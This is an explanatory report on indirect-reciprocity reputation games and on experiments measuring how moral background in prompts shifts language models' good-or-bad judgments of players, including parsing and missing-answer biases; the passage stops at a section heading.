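# How moral background in a prompt changes language models' judgments in reciprocity games, and how to test the effect

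## Reputation games and the rules for judging players

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. People help those who have helped others, so someone who helps can expect help later from a third person who saw or heard about it. Biologists and economists study it with small games in which one player can accept a loss to benefit another, and an observer then judges that player good or bad. In some recent work, the observer is a large language model. The researcher describes what a player did, and to whom, and asks the model to judge the player.

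That verdict depends partly on what else the prompt (the text the model receives) contains. Moral background is text that supplies a moral rule, goal, permission or point of view without changing the case. Two experiments measured its effect. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge two-player cases and tested four added instructions on some of them. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge three-player cases and tested two kinds of background. Both teams compared the models' verdicts with rules for which theorists can calculate the effect on cooperation, so this section explains the games and rules first.

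### Two games

Both games are social dilemmas. Each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if no one does.

In the donation game, a donor can cooperate by paying a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b > c > 0, or defect by doing nothing, which leaves both with zero. If c = 1 and b = 5, a player who helps once and receives help once finishes with 4, while a player who neither gives nor receives help finishes with zero. A player who receives help but refuses to give it finishes with 5, which creates a temptation to defect.

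Direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you may later help me, can sustain cooperation only if the same two people meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked whether cooperation could survive without repeated meetings. In their model, every player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Helping takes c from the donor's payoff and adds b to the recipient's. They simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1, drew 125 donor-recipient pairs in each generation, and let players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, the only strategy left was k = 0, which helps anyone whose score is not negative.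 Cooperation had prevailed even though players almost never met the same partner twice. In a simpler version with only two scores, Nowak and Sigmund showed that cooperation requires the chance of knowing a recipient's score to exceed c/b. With c = 1 and b = 5, donors must know the scores of more than one recipient in five.

Groups need another game. In the public goods game of Wei and colleagues, each of n players decides whether to put c into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a synergy factor R, greater than 1 and smaller than n, and all n players split the result equally, whether or not they paid in. With n_C contributors, a defector gets R × c × n_C / n and a contributor gets the same amount minus c. For three players, R = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are these:

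| Contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

When all three players contribute, the pool doubles from 3 to 6 and each player receives 2, for a net gain of 1. If one withholds, the pool doubles from 2 to 4, and the defector gains 4/3 while each contributor gains 1/3. In every row, the temptation to withhold comes from the same net loss of 1/3 per unit contributed, because the contributor gets back only 2/3 of the unit. Each of the other two players also receives 2/3.

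A donor can refuse a bad recipient without affecting anyone else, but a player in the public goods game who withholds because one co-player is bad also withholds from the good co-player. This difference matters for moral judgment.

### Choosing an action and judging one

A player uses an *action rule* to decide when to help and when to refuse. An observer uses an *assessment rule* to decide which actions earn a good reputation and which a bad one. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) call the two rules together a social norm, whereas Wei and colleagues and Pires and colleagues use "social norm" for the assessment rule alone and call the action rule a strategy. The distinction between the rules matters here because both experiments asked language models to judge, and a model that approves of a refusal might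 not refuse if it were playing.

Reputations in these models take two values, good and bad. Assessment rules differ in how much an observer looks at before assigning one:

- Under a first-order rule, only at the action. The table has two entries.
- Under a second-order rule, at the action and the recipient's reputation. Four entries.
- Under a third-order rule, at the donor's own current reputation as well. Eight entries.

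Observers can distinguish a refusal to help a good person from a refusal to help a bad one only under rules of second order or higher. Theorists call refusing to help a bad person *justified defection* when it does not damage the refuser's reputation. Here, the term covers any refusal made because the recipient has a bad reputation, however observers judge it.

Pires and colleagues write a second-order rule as four numbers, d = (d_GC, d_GD, d_BC, d_BD). In each subscript, the first letter gives the recipient's reputation (good or bad) and the second gives the donor's action (cooperate or defect). Each number is the probability that the donor is judged good. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, describe four of these rules as the most common.

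| Rule | d_GC | d_GD | d_BC | d_BD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Helping is good, refusing is bad |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Only refusing a good recipient is bad |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Help the good and refuse the bad; all else is bad |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only helping a good recipient is good |

(Image scoring is really a first-order rule written out in second-order form, which is why its two halves are identical.)

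The first two columns are the same in every row, since nobody in this literature disputes that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) points out that the choice of a rule therefore depends on how to judge people who help or refuse bad recipients. The four rules cover every possible combination of values in the last two columns. When moral background moves a model from one of these rules towards another, the change must appear in d_BC or d_BD.

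The Methods section of Pires and colleagues misprints the vector for stern judging as (1,0,0,0), which is shunning. The text next to the vector describes helping good players and defecting against bad ones, so the intended vector is (1,0,0,1), which matches the entries for stern judging in Glynatsi and colleagues' table.

### Why image scoring is vulnerable

Under image scoring, a player who punishes a defector by refusing help lowers his own score, because observers mark down any refusal, whatever the reason. Nowak and Sigmund noted this flaw themselves.

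We can calculate that loss from the analysis by Glynatsi and colleagues. They call a pair of rules evolutionarily stable if, in a population that follows it, rare newcomers with any other action rule earn strictly less. To test for this, they calculate what a good reputation is worth over the long run. If everyone helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, and observers ignore the donor's own past reputation, a good reputation is worth exactly b. This is because a player's reputation lasts until their next turn as donor, and between two such turns they are the recipient once on average, receiving b if their reputation is good and nothing if it is bad.

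Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient saves c but forfeits a good reputation worth b. Since b exceeds c (5 against 1 with the numbers used above), the donor does better to help. Adding errors does not solve this problem. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, the donor does better to help a good recipient only when (1 − 2μ)b is greater than c, and to refuse a bad one only when (1 − 2μ)b is less than c. For image scoring to work, both conditions would have to hold, which is impossible.

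So self-interested players drift towards helping everybody, which lets defectors exploit them. Nowak and Sigmund saw this in their long simulations with mutation. Discriminating players displaced defectors, unconditional helpers then spread among the discriminators by chance, and the defectors came back, in endless cycles. The standard model establishes only that discrimination cannot last in a fixed, fully informed population when observers lower a player's reputation for every refusal. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard*, found that a stable mixture of discriminating and undiscriminating helpers can keep defectors out if a player's social network grows over time.

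Changing d_BD from 0 to 1 removes the problem. Under simple standing, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps a good reputation whether or not they help, and refusing gives the higher payoff. Under stern judging, the donor stays good only by refusing. Shunning removes the incentive to help bad recipients in a different way, because the donor gets a bad reputation either way and refusing still gives the higher payoff. But a donor can then lose a good reputation just by meeting a bad recipient, so bad reputations spread to people who have done nothing wrong.

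### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa (2004, 2006) searched systematically for stable rules, as Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) describe in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. A two-player action rule based on both players' reputations has four entries, which gives 16 possible rules. A third-order assessment rule has eight entries, which gives 256. Of the 4,096 combinations, only eight both sustained a high level of cooperation and were evolutionarily stable in the donation game. These are known as the leading eight.

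Glynatsi and colleagues identify four principles that the eight share. Good donors help good recipients and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good. A bad donor can recover a good reputation by helping a good recipient. These principles fix five of the eight entries in the assessment table: a good or bad donor helping a good recipient, a good or bad donor refusing a good recipient, and a good donor refusing a bad recipient. The other three entries cover a good donor who helps a bad recipient and a bad donor who either helps or refuses one. Each of these three can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, one for each member of the family.

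Under all eight, every donor helps good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. The action rules differ only when a bad donor meets a bad recipient, where two of the eight prescribe helping and six prescribe refusing.

Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order rules among the leading eight. Image scoring and shunning are excluded because, under both, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes bad. The leading eight differ on whether helping a bad recipient is good, as under simple standing, or bad, as under stern judging. Simple standing and stern judging are both stable in the donation game with public reputations.

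Peña and colleagues recently enlarged the search to 1,048,576 combinations by letting observers also consider the co-player's action, and they tested each combination in three kinds of two-player dilemma. Only two of the leading eight, stern judging and a third-order rule called consistent standing, were in the most stable group. Observers in that group judge a player good if and only if the player acts as the society's own action rule prescribes. Four others, including simple standing, treat a good donor's help to a bad recipient as good, and unconditional helpers can invade them in stag hunts, games in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. All of the original eight remain stable in the donation game. Using them to grade a model's judgments assumes that the model is judging that game and that everyone agrees on the players' reputations.

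### From one recipient to a group

With three players, a focal player faces two co-players, who may both be good, both be bad, or be one of each (a *mixed group*). The focal player can also be good or bad, so there are six situations. An action rule needs one entry for each situation, and an assessment rule needs one for each of the two actions in each situation, or twelve. These eighteen binary entries give 2^18 = 262,144 possible pairs of rules, and Wei and colleagues checked all of them by computer.

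Wei and colleagues allowed three kinds of error, each at a rate of 2 per cent: a player who means to contribute fails to, an observer mistakenly assigns a good reputation, or an observer mistakenly assigns a bad one. At R = 2 they found 656 evolutionarily stable pairs with a cooperative action rule. As they lowered R, and with it the gain from working together, the number fell to 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1. These last pairs, which they call the "successful 128", had earned the highest payoffs all along, above 90 per cent of what full cooperation without errors would bring.

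Their assessment rules have five entries in common, and the parallel with the leading eight is close:

| What the observer sees | Leading eight (two players) | Successful 128 (three players) |
|---|---|---|
| A good or bad player helps | Good, if the recipient is good | Good, if both co-players are good |
| A good or bad player refuses | Bad, if the recipient is good | Bad, if both co-players are good |
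| A good player refuses | Good, if the recipient is bad | Good, if exactly one co-player is bad |
| Entries left free | 3 | 7 |

The first two rows cover two fixed entries each, and the third covers one. The other seven entries are free, which gives 2^7 = 128 assessment rules, each stable with exactly one cooperative action rule. In all of these action rules, players contribute when both co-players are good, and a good player withholds when one of them is bad. Wei and colleagues summarize this as "all good, help; one bad, halt". The pattern also held with four players, where 2,048 pairs of assessment and action rules fit it, again with five entries fixed and the other eleven free.

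In their paper, the caption of a supplementary figure that compares the two-player and three-player principles uses BB (two bad co-players) in the entry for a good player's refusal. The main text uses GB (one good and one bad), and the derivation supports the main text.

Wei and colleagues explain that the mixed group is decisive, and the group with two bad co-players is not, because mutants are rare. The natural extension of the two-player rule would be to refuse when both co-players are bad and to cooperate when only one is, but stability depends on what happens when a few defectors have just appeared in a population where almost everyone is good. If 2 per cent of players are bad and groups form at random, a player meets exactly one bad co-player in 3.92 per cent of groups and two in 0.04 per cent, a ratio of 98 to 1. The ratio grows without limit as defectors become rarer.

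At R = 2, a lone defector earns 4/3 in nearly every group if good players withhold only when they have at least two bad co-players. Cooperators earn just 1 among themselves, so defection spreads. If good players withhold when they have even one bad co-player, the defector earns 4/3 only until the bad reputation is established, and almost always 0 after that. The good players in the defector's group also earn 0 in that round, but in a large population each of them seldom meets the defector. Observers must also approve of this withholding. Otherwise the players who withhold lose their own good standing, which is the same problem that image scoring has.

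The same reasoning explains the free entries, which a stable assessment rule may mark as either good or bad. A player hardly ever faces two bad co-players, so selection has little effect on how the rule judges refusal there. The rule may also judge a good player who *helps* in a mixed group either way, because the principle requires only that refusing there be acceptable. A model's answers therefore fit the theory only if they approve of refusal in the mixed group, but they may approve or disapprove of refusal against two bad co-players, even though punishment intuitively seems most justified there.

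The 128 successful pairs keep defectors out even when the gains from cooperation are small, as long as R exceeds roughly 1 + (2/3)μ_G + γ(μ_e + μ_B). Here μ_e is the rate of failed contributions, μ_G and μ_B are the rates of mistaken good and mistaken bad verdicts, and γ is 2, 4/3, 2/3 or 0, depending on the pair. If all three error rates are 2 per cent, the thresholds are about 1.093, 1.067, 1.040 and 1.013 respectively. These thresholds are consistent with the search, in which all 128 pairs survive at R = 1.1 and only the 24 with γ = 0 survive at R = 1.02.

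Wei and colleagues call the motto necessary and sufficient for cooperation, but their own counts do not support this for every R. At R = 2, another 528 stable pairs have a cooperative action rule but do not follow the motto. The pairs that follow it are those that cooperate at the highest level and remain stable when the gains are small.

The argument from rare mutants also assumes a population that is already mostly good. In 12 of the 128 pairs, a population that starts with too many bad reputations slides into a state where nearly everyone is bad and nobody contributes, because bad players have too few ways to recover. Whether this can happen depends on the entries that stability leaves free. Mistaken bad verdicts must also far outnumber mistaken good ones. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, the bad state did not appear at ratios of 20 to 1 or lower.

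### Putting a case to a language model

A *system prompt* is a standing instruction, sent before the question, that sets the model's role and the form of its answer. A *user prompt* is the question itself, here a single case to judge. *Temperature* controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next piece of text. Both teams set it to 0, where the model should always choose the most probable piece. Wei and colleagues' system prompt cast the model as an "assessment engine", and their user prompt gave the two possible actions, the cost, the synergy factor, the reputations and the action to judge. They added the moral background to the system prompt and left the user prompt unchanged, so the model judged the same case with and without that background.

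## Reading a model's assessment rule from its answers

A shift is the difference between two measurements of the same entry, one with moral background in the prompt and one without. The measurement without it is the baseline. Obtaining a baseline takes five steps:

1. List the entries of the rule. A second-order rule for two players has four, and the third-order rule that Wei and colleagues use for three players has twelve.
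2. Write at least one case for each entry, changing only the reputations and the action from one entry to the next.
3. Ask for a verdict and permit only two answers.
4. Convert each answer into a number, 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and decide in advance what to do with answers that are neither.
5. Average the numbers for each entry.

If a model approves 30 of 100 refusals to help a bad recipient, its d_BD is 0.30. The tables in the previous section contain only ones and zeros, but a model's entries usually fall between the two. The procedure gives a full set of entries even for a model that answers at random, in which case they would all be close to 0.5.

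### The two-player cases

Pires and colleagues built their cases from five templates. Each template introduces two named people, gives the earlier verdict on the recipient (good or bad), describes the donor helping or not helping, and asks for an opinion of the donor. One case, shortened, is: you know Liam and Mei; the last time you watched Mei deal with someone, you thought she was bad; now she asks Liam for food, and he chooses not to help; what do you think of Liam? Each prompt ends with an instruction to answer only "good" or "bad".

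The names come from a list of 16, half of them male and half female, with four each from Western, East Asian, sub-Saharan African, and Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds. Since the donor and the recipient must have different names, there are 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs. The gap for the topic is filled with one of eight descriptions of a request for help, or left empty. Four descriptions mention money or food, and the other four mention only help. In each group, two descriptions include the fact that helping has a cost to the donor and a larger benefit to the recipient, and two leave this out.

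Each entry is tested once with every combination of five templates, 240 pairs of names and nine topics (counting the empty one), which makes 10,800 cases per entry and 43,200 for all four. If a model answers every case, a difference between two of its entries can therefore come only from the recipient's reputation or the donor's action.

These cases never state the donor's own earlier reputation, so they can measure only a second-order rule. They can show whether a model's answers resemble simple standing or stern judging, but they cannot identify any other member of the leading eight.

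At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so the variation within an entry comes from differences between the cases. GPT-4o's d_BD of 0.685 means that it approved the refusal in roughly 68.5 per cent of the cases that yielded a usable answer. It does not mean that any one case had a 68.5 per cent chance of approval, because a model can reach an intermediate average by always approving refusals under some topics and never under others.

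### Parsing the answers

Models do not always keep to the two permitted words. The parser, which converted answers into numbers, checked only the first non-empty paragraph. It recorded 1 if that paragraph contained "good" but not "bad", 0 if it contained "bad" but not "good", and 0.5 if the answer was "neutral". Pires and colleagues discarded all other answers and averaged the scores.

Three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B, lost a large share of their answers in this way. The first two often declined to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that it had too little information to call anyone good or bad, and Phi-4 replied that the assessment depended on ethical perspectives and personal values.

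Llama 2 13B usually did give a verdict, but in a long answer. The example that Pires and colleagues print calls the donor bad and then mentions the qualities that a good person needs. The parser rejected it because it contains both "good" and "bad", although its meaning is clear. The parser also rejected a few answers from Gemma 2 27B. One of them began with a stray phrase and gave its verdict, "bad", in the next paragraph, which the parser did not check.

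A better parser would recover the last two kinds of answer. The same rules also count "not good" as approval, because it contains "good" and does not contain "bad", and this error would be harder to notice. Anyone who runs such a test should read a sample of the accepted answers as well as the rejected ones.

When a model refuses to judge, no parser can recover a judgment from its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 refuse mostly in cases where the donor does not help and in cases that leave out the costs and benefits. Their refusals therefore mostly affect d_GD and d_BD, and d_BD is one of the two entries in which the four common rules differ.

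### How missing answers bias an entry

Suppose that a share r of the answers for an entry is missing and that the valid answers average m. If the missing verdicts would have averaged q, the complete entry would be

(1 − r)m + rq,

and the reported value m differs from it by r(m − q). Discarding answers does no harm if the model would have approved just as often in the cases it declined to judge. Otherwise the error grows with the share of missing answers. Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the complete entry lies somewhere between (1 − r)m and (1 − r)m + r.

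Phi-4 has a reported d_BD of 0.529. If a hypothetical 40 per cent of the answers for this entry were missing, the value with all answers included could be anywhere from 0.317 to 0.717. The lower end is closer to image scoring and the upper end to simple standing. Pires and colleagues chart the share of discarded answers by model, by type of name and by topic, but not by entry, so readers cannot calculate the actual limits from their paper.

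The bias could raise or lower the reported values. If the long answers discarded for Llama 2 13B were mostly explanations of why a donor was bad, as in the printed example, then its reported d_BD is too high. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4, some of the discarded answers came from cases that do not mention costs. On average, the 21 models judged refusing a bad recipient more leniently when the request was vague and mentioned no costs than when it was concrete and stated them. If these two models follow the same pattern, the discarded answers were the more lenient ones and the reported entries are too low.

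Missing answers can also produce a shift when no verdict has changed. If a model approves 30 of 100 refusals, disapproves 30 and declines to judge the other 40, its entry is 30/60, or 0.5. If adding moral background leads it to disapprove all 40 of the cases it had declined to judge, while its original 60 verdicts stay the same, the entry drops to 30/100, or 0.3. To detect this, a tester can report the share of missing answers for every entry under every prompt, then recompute the shift using only the cases that received a valid answer both with and without the background.

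### The baselines of 21 models

The 21 models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so these baselines apply only to the versions tested. They are still the wider of the two comparisons in this report's central experiments.

The models gave nearly the same judgments about good recipients. Nineteen of the 21 approved helping a good recipient in every valid answer, and the exceptions were Gemma 2 27B (96.1 per cent) and Llama 3.1 8B (84.7 per cent). Fifteen models approved fewer than 6 per cent of refusals to help a good recipient, and another five approved between 14 and 25 per cent. Llama 2 7B, which approved nearly everything, approved 84.9 per cent of these refusals.

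The models differed widely in how they judged actions toward bad recipients. Fifteen approved of helping a bad recipient at a rate of at least 0.95, but the lowest rate among the others was 0.265. Approval of refusing to help one ranged from 0.007 to 0.835. The table gives the values that Pires and colleagues measured. The last column adds the nearest of the four named rules, by straight-line distance between the model's pair (d_BC, d_BD) and the pair that defines each rule.

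| Model | d_GD | d_BC | d_BD | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.614 | 0.013 | Image scoring |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.030 | Image scoring |
| Mistral Small | 0.004 | 0.983 | 0.107 | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 | Image scoring |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.206 | Image scoring |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.142 | 1.000 | 0.300 | Image scoring |
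| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.059 | 1.000 | 0.302 | Image scoring |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.311 | Image scoring |
| Mistral Large | 0.015 | 0.989 | 0.358 | Image scoring |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.033 | 0.993 | 0.497 | Image scoring |
| Grok 2 | 0.000 | 0.723 | 0.506 | Simple standing |
| Phi-4 | 0.029 | 1.000 | 0.529 | Simple standing |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.158 | 0.999 | 0.529 | Simple standing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.145 | 0.996 | 0.621 | Simple standing |
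| DeepSeek R1 | 0.025 | 0.838 | 0.684 | Simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 | Simple standing |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.025 | 0.620 | 0.699 | Simple standing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.250 | 0.970 | 0.734 | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.007 | Shunning |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.835 | None (approves nearly everything) |

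Phi-3.5 Mini's answers match image scoring almost exactly, at a distance of 0.03. GPT-4o is closest to simple standing, at 0.32, and is 0.69 from image scoring. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model close to stern judging, also at 0.32. Gemma 2 27B falls between shunning, at 0.46, and image scoring, at 0.54, and Pires and colleagues describe it as a mixture of the two.

The entries themselves are more useful for measuring the effect of moral background than the name of the nearest rule. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4 have almost identical entries but fall under different rules, because one is just below 0.5 and the other just above. A small shift could change the rule assigned to either model, while a much larger one could leave Phi-3.5 Mini under image scoring.

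The baseline also limits the shift that a test can detect. Phi-3.5 Mini already approves every act of helping a bad recipient, so its d_BC cannot rise. The d_BD of Gemma 2 27B can fall by at most 0.007, so an instruction that encourages disapproval of refusals would appear to have no effect on it, even if the instruction strongly affected a model that started at 0.5.

In most families, the newer or larger model approves more refusals to help bad recipients. The entry rises from 0.311 in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.685 in GPT-4o, from 0.030 in Phi-3.5 Mini to 0.529 in Phi-4, and from 0.135 in Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.621 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Gemma, however, it falls from 0.497 in the 9-billion-parameter version to 0.007 in the 27-billion-parameter version. A tester therefore needs a new baseline for each model version.

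### The three-player baseline

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their cases between September and December 2025. For each type of prompt, they asked each model for a verdict on each of the twelve entries 50 times, for a total of 600 answers per model.

The models had to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields, giving a label (1 for approval, 0 for disapproval) and a rationale of at most 15 words. This format avoids most of the parsing problems that long answers caused in the two-player study. The rationale may also help a researcher notice that a model has misread the case, though it may not reveal what produced the label.

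Repeating a case 50 times, rather than varying it 10,800 times, shows how steady the verdict is for one prompt but not whether it would stay the same with different names, settings or phrasing. The published prompt also leaves the synergy factor blank, and the Methods section doesn't include the value used or whether it varied between runs. Someone repeating the experiment would have to find that out from the code.

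The basic prompt contains no rule of thumb or stated moral goal, but it does give some guidance. It asks the model to consider how the action treats people with different "status tags", how the focal player's own tag affects expectations, and what costs and benefits the setting implies. It adds that no single reason should automatically settle the matter. The prompt calls the two actions X and Y to avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect", but its descriptions of them are less neutral than these labels. X means voluntarily taking on a personal burden to make a shared outcome possible, and Y means not doing so.

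Under this prompt, both models tended to approve of contributing and disapprove of withholding in almost every combination of reputations. Wei and colleagues conclude that the pattern closely resembles image scoring. This is surprising because the prompt includes an explicit instruction to consider status, which image scoring ignores. One possible reason is that the sample prompt does not explain how a player earns a good or bad tag, so a model has less reason to treat withholding from a badly tagged player as a response to past behaviour.

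The apparent break with the two-player trend, in which newer models were more willing to approve refusals, may reflect differences between the two studies, which have no model in common and use cases that differ in many ways. Withholding in a mixed group hurts a good co-player, which might explain disapproval there, but not when both co-players are bad. The abstract setting, the unexplained tags and the question itself could each have contributed. Separating these possible causes would require running the same models on both sets of cases.

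### A good person or an acceptable action

Pires and colleagues ask the model whether its opinion of the donor is good or bad. Wei and colleagues ask "Is this action acceptable?" and treat a yes as giving the donor a good reputation. The two questions can have different answers.

Most people would find it acceptable to refuse a loan to a neighbour who never repays his debts, because the refusal breaks no obligation, but few would think better of the person who refused. An act only has to meet a minimum standard to be acceptable, and a good reputation may require more than that. Conversely, an observer might consider a gift to a known cheat unacceptable, because it rewards cheating, and still think the giver kind.

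If acceptability is the easier standard to meet, Wei and colleagues' question should have raised approval of withholding, all else being equal. Approval was still low, so the choice of question is a poor explanation for that result, although it could have inflated approval elsewhere in the table.

The difference between approving an action and judging the person could matter most for players who already have a bad reputation. Suppose a bad player contributes to a group with two good co-players. Nearly anyone would call the contribution acceptable, but a model could do so and still regard the player as bad. The table would then wrongly show that the contribution restores the player's good reputation. This error would matter for the theory because the "successful 128" rules all allow recovery in this situation.

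Asking about the person also has a drawback, because a single act is weak evidence about someone's character. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar reason when it declined to answer. Asking about the act might produce fewer refusals, but the researcher would then have to justify inferring a person's reputation from approval of the act.

Each entry in an assessment rule is the reputation a player has after acting. A prompt can ask for it directly by giving the player's current reputation, describing the action, and asking whether the reputation should now be good or bad. Asking the same model both this question and the one about acceptability, on the same cases, would show which entries depend on the question. If a player with a bad reputation contributes, for example, the model might answer that the action is acceptable but that the player's reputation should still be bad.

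## Adding heuristic intuitions or moral information in a three-player game

Wei and colleagues tried two kinds of moral background on their three-player cases. The leading-eight prompt adds two rules of thumb from the two-player game. The moral-information prompt sets the goal of finding rules that sustain cooperation and permits the model to approve some refusals. Under the basic prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given verdicts close to image scoring, and under both new prompts they moved away from it. But they seldom approved of withholding in a mixed group, as "one bad, halt" requires, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the two prompts contain.

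### The leading-eight prompt

To make this prompt, Wei and colleagues kept the basic system prompt and appended a paragraph of background knowledge, which they marked as a two-player reference "for intuition only". It lists two properties of successful rules in two-player settings:

- Nice: providing to a recipient with a good tag earns approval and withholding from one earns disapproval, whatever the actor's own tag.
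- Justice: when an actor with a good tag withholds from a recipient with a bad tag, the refusal earns approval as a "sanction against exploitation".

Together, Nice and Justice cover exactly the five entries that the leading eight share, so the summary is accurate. The prompt does not cover the other three, which concern a good player who helps a bad one and a bad player who meets another bad player.

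The word "successful" is fair for this kind of game, because Peña and colleagues found all eight stable across the whole class of two-player prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and the public goods game has the same structure of incentives. The weak point is the step from one recipient to two. The prompt's only guidance there is to treat the two properties as "non-binding inspiration", so a model could ignore them without disobeying.

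The paragraph also defines the tags, which the basic prompt does not. A good tag means "previously approved" and a bad tag means "previously disapproved". These definitions alone could cause some of the shift under this prompt. To find out how much, a tester could add only the definitions to the basic prompt and measure the entries again.

### The moral-information prompt

Here Wei and colleagues rewrote the opening of the system prompt so that the "assessment engine" is "studying which assessment rules sustain cooperation over time" in repeated three-player interactions, and which deter free riding. The model still returns a label for one action, but it now has to choose that label as part of a rule that achieves those goals. The word "repeated" also adds a fact about the case, because the user prompt describes the case without mentioning repetition.

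Three criteria follow, with no weights or order of priority: stable mutual contribution over time, less "unjustified exploitation/free riding", and fair treatment of all participants. The word "unjustified" leaves the model to decide which refusals are justified, which is the main point on which image scoring and the leading eight differ.

The next sentence is a warning that sustaining cooperation does not mean always approving of cooperation or always disapproving of defection. It is the only sentence in either background that gives a model a direct reason to disapprove of help.

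The permission to sanction comes last. "In some contexts", withholding from "negative-status recipient(s)" can be acceptable "if it aims to deter exploitation", which the prompt distinguishes from opportunistic free riding. The bracketed "(s)" suggests that one bad recipient may be enough, but leaves unclear what to do if the other co-player is good. The condition about aims is hard to apply because the user prompt describes what the player did but not why.

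The rest of the system prompt, including its guidance on status and costs, is the same as in the basic version. Wei and colleagues print these texts as examples, so anyone repeating the experiment should use the exact prompts from their public code. Each prompt also changes several things at once, so comparing it with the basic prompt cannot show which phrase changed a verdict.

### How the verdicts changed

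Wei and colleagues describe the direction of the changes in their text and show the size of each shift in their figures, where tables give the share of approvals for each entry. The table here lists the reported directions alongside the guidance in each prompt and what the "successful 128" rules require.

| Action judged | Guidance in the leading-eight prompt | Guidance in the moral-information prompt | Verdict in the successful 128 | Reported result under both prompts |
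|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good player contributes; both co-players are bad | None | Approval is not automatic | Either | Approval falls |
| A good player withholds; both co-players are bad | Approve, by Justice | Can be acceptable | Either | Approval rises |
| A bad player withholds; both co-players are bad | None | Can be acceptable | Either | Approval rises |
| A good player withholds; one co-player is bad | Nice and Justice conflict | Can be acceptable, but fairness to the good co-player counts against it | Approve | Approval in a minority of cases |

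The models' answers changed most when both co-players were bad, a case in which stability does not determine the verdicts. The models mostly gave the wrong answer for the one entry in the table that stability does determine.

Justice more or less dictates the rise in approval when a good player withheld help, but two other changes under the leading-eight prompt go beyond its text. Approval fell when a good player helped bad ones, although neither Nice nor Justice lowers a good player's standing for this. Approval also rose when a bad player withheld help, although Justice applies only to actors with a good tag. The two properties may have led the models to favor stricter treatment of bad players in general. The models may also have been influenced by training data about the leading eight, which the prompt mentions by name, or by the explanation of the tags.

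Wei and colleagues' phrase "a minority of cases" could describe two different results. This entry covers four combinations of model and enriched prompt, with 50 answers each. Suppose 40 of the 200 answers, or 20 per cent, were approvals. If each combination produced 10, the principle would sometimes be accepted in all four. If one combination produced all 40, one model would have mostly accepted the principle under one prompt, and the other three combinations would have always rejected it. A tester should therefore report the four combinations separately. The paper's description is much the same when the actions are labelled "cooperate" and "defect" instead of X and Y.

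No replication of the experiment or published reply to it seems to have appeared since April 2026. The closest later work measures what models choose or advise, rather than how they judge others. *SODE* (2026), a framework for studying social behaviour in language-model agents, pairs agents for a single round with strangers who have high, medium or low public scores, and measures how often they cooperate with each group.

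Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, come closer to testing the effect of a stated goal. They asked three open-weight models, Qwen 3.8, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, to advise a player in a snowdrift game. Both players gain $3 if at least one of them cooperates. Cooperating costs $1.50, which the players split if they both cooperate. The prompt also gave the percentage of the community who believed that cooperating was good. When the prompt didn't say how that belief should matter, the models tended to advise cooperation less often as the percentage rose. This makes sense for a player who wants to exploit others, because if the percentage is the chance that the partner will cooperate, defecting earns more on average once it passes two thirds. When the prompt added that the player cared about money, conforming to the community and self-consistency, the trend reversed.

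Both conditions gave the models the same information about the community, so a list of what matters was enough to change how they used it. The criteria in the moral-information prompt could similarly change judgments, separately from any effect of the permission to sanction.

### Why the mixed group is ambiguous

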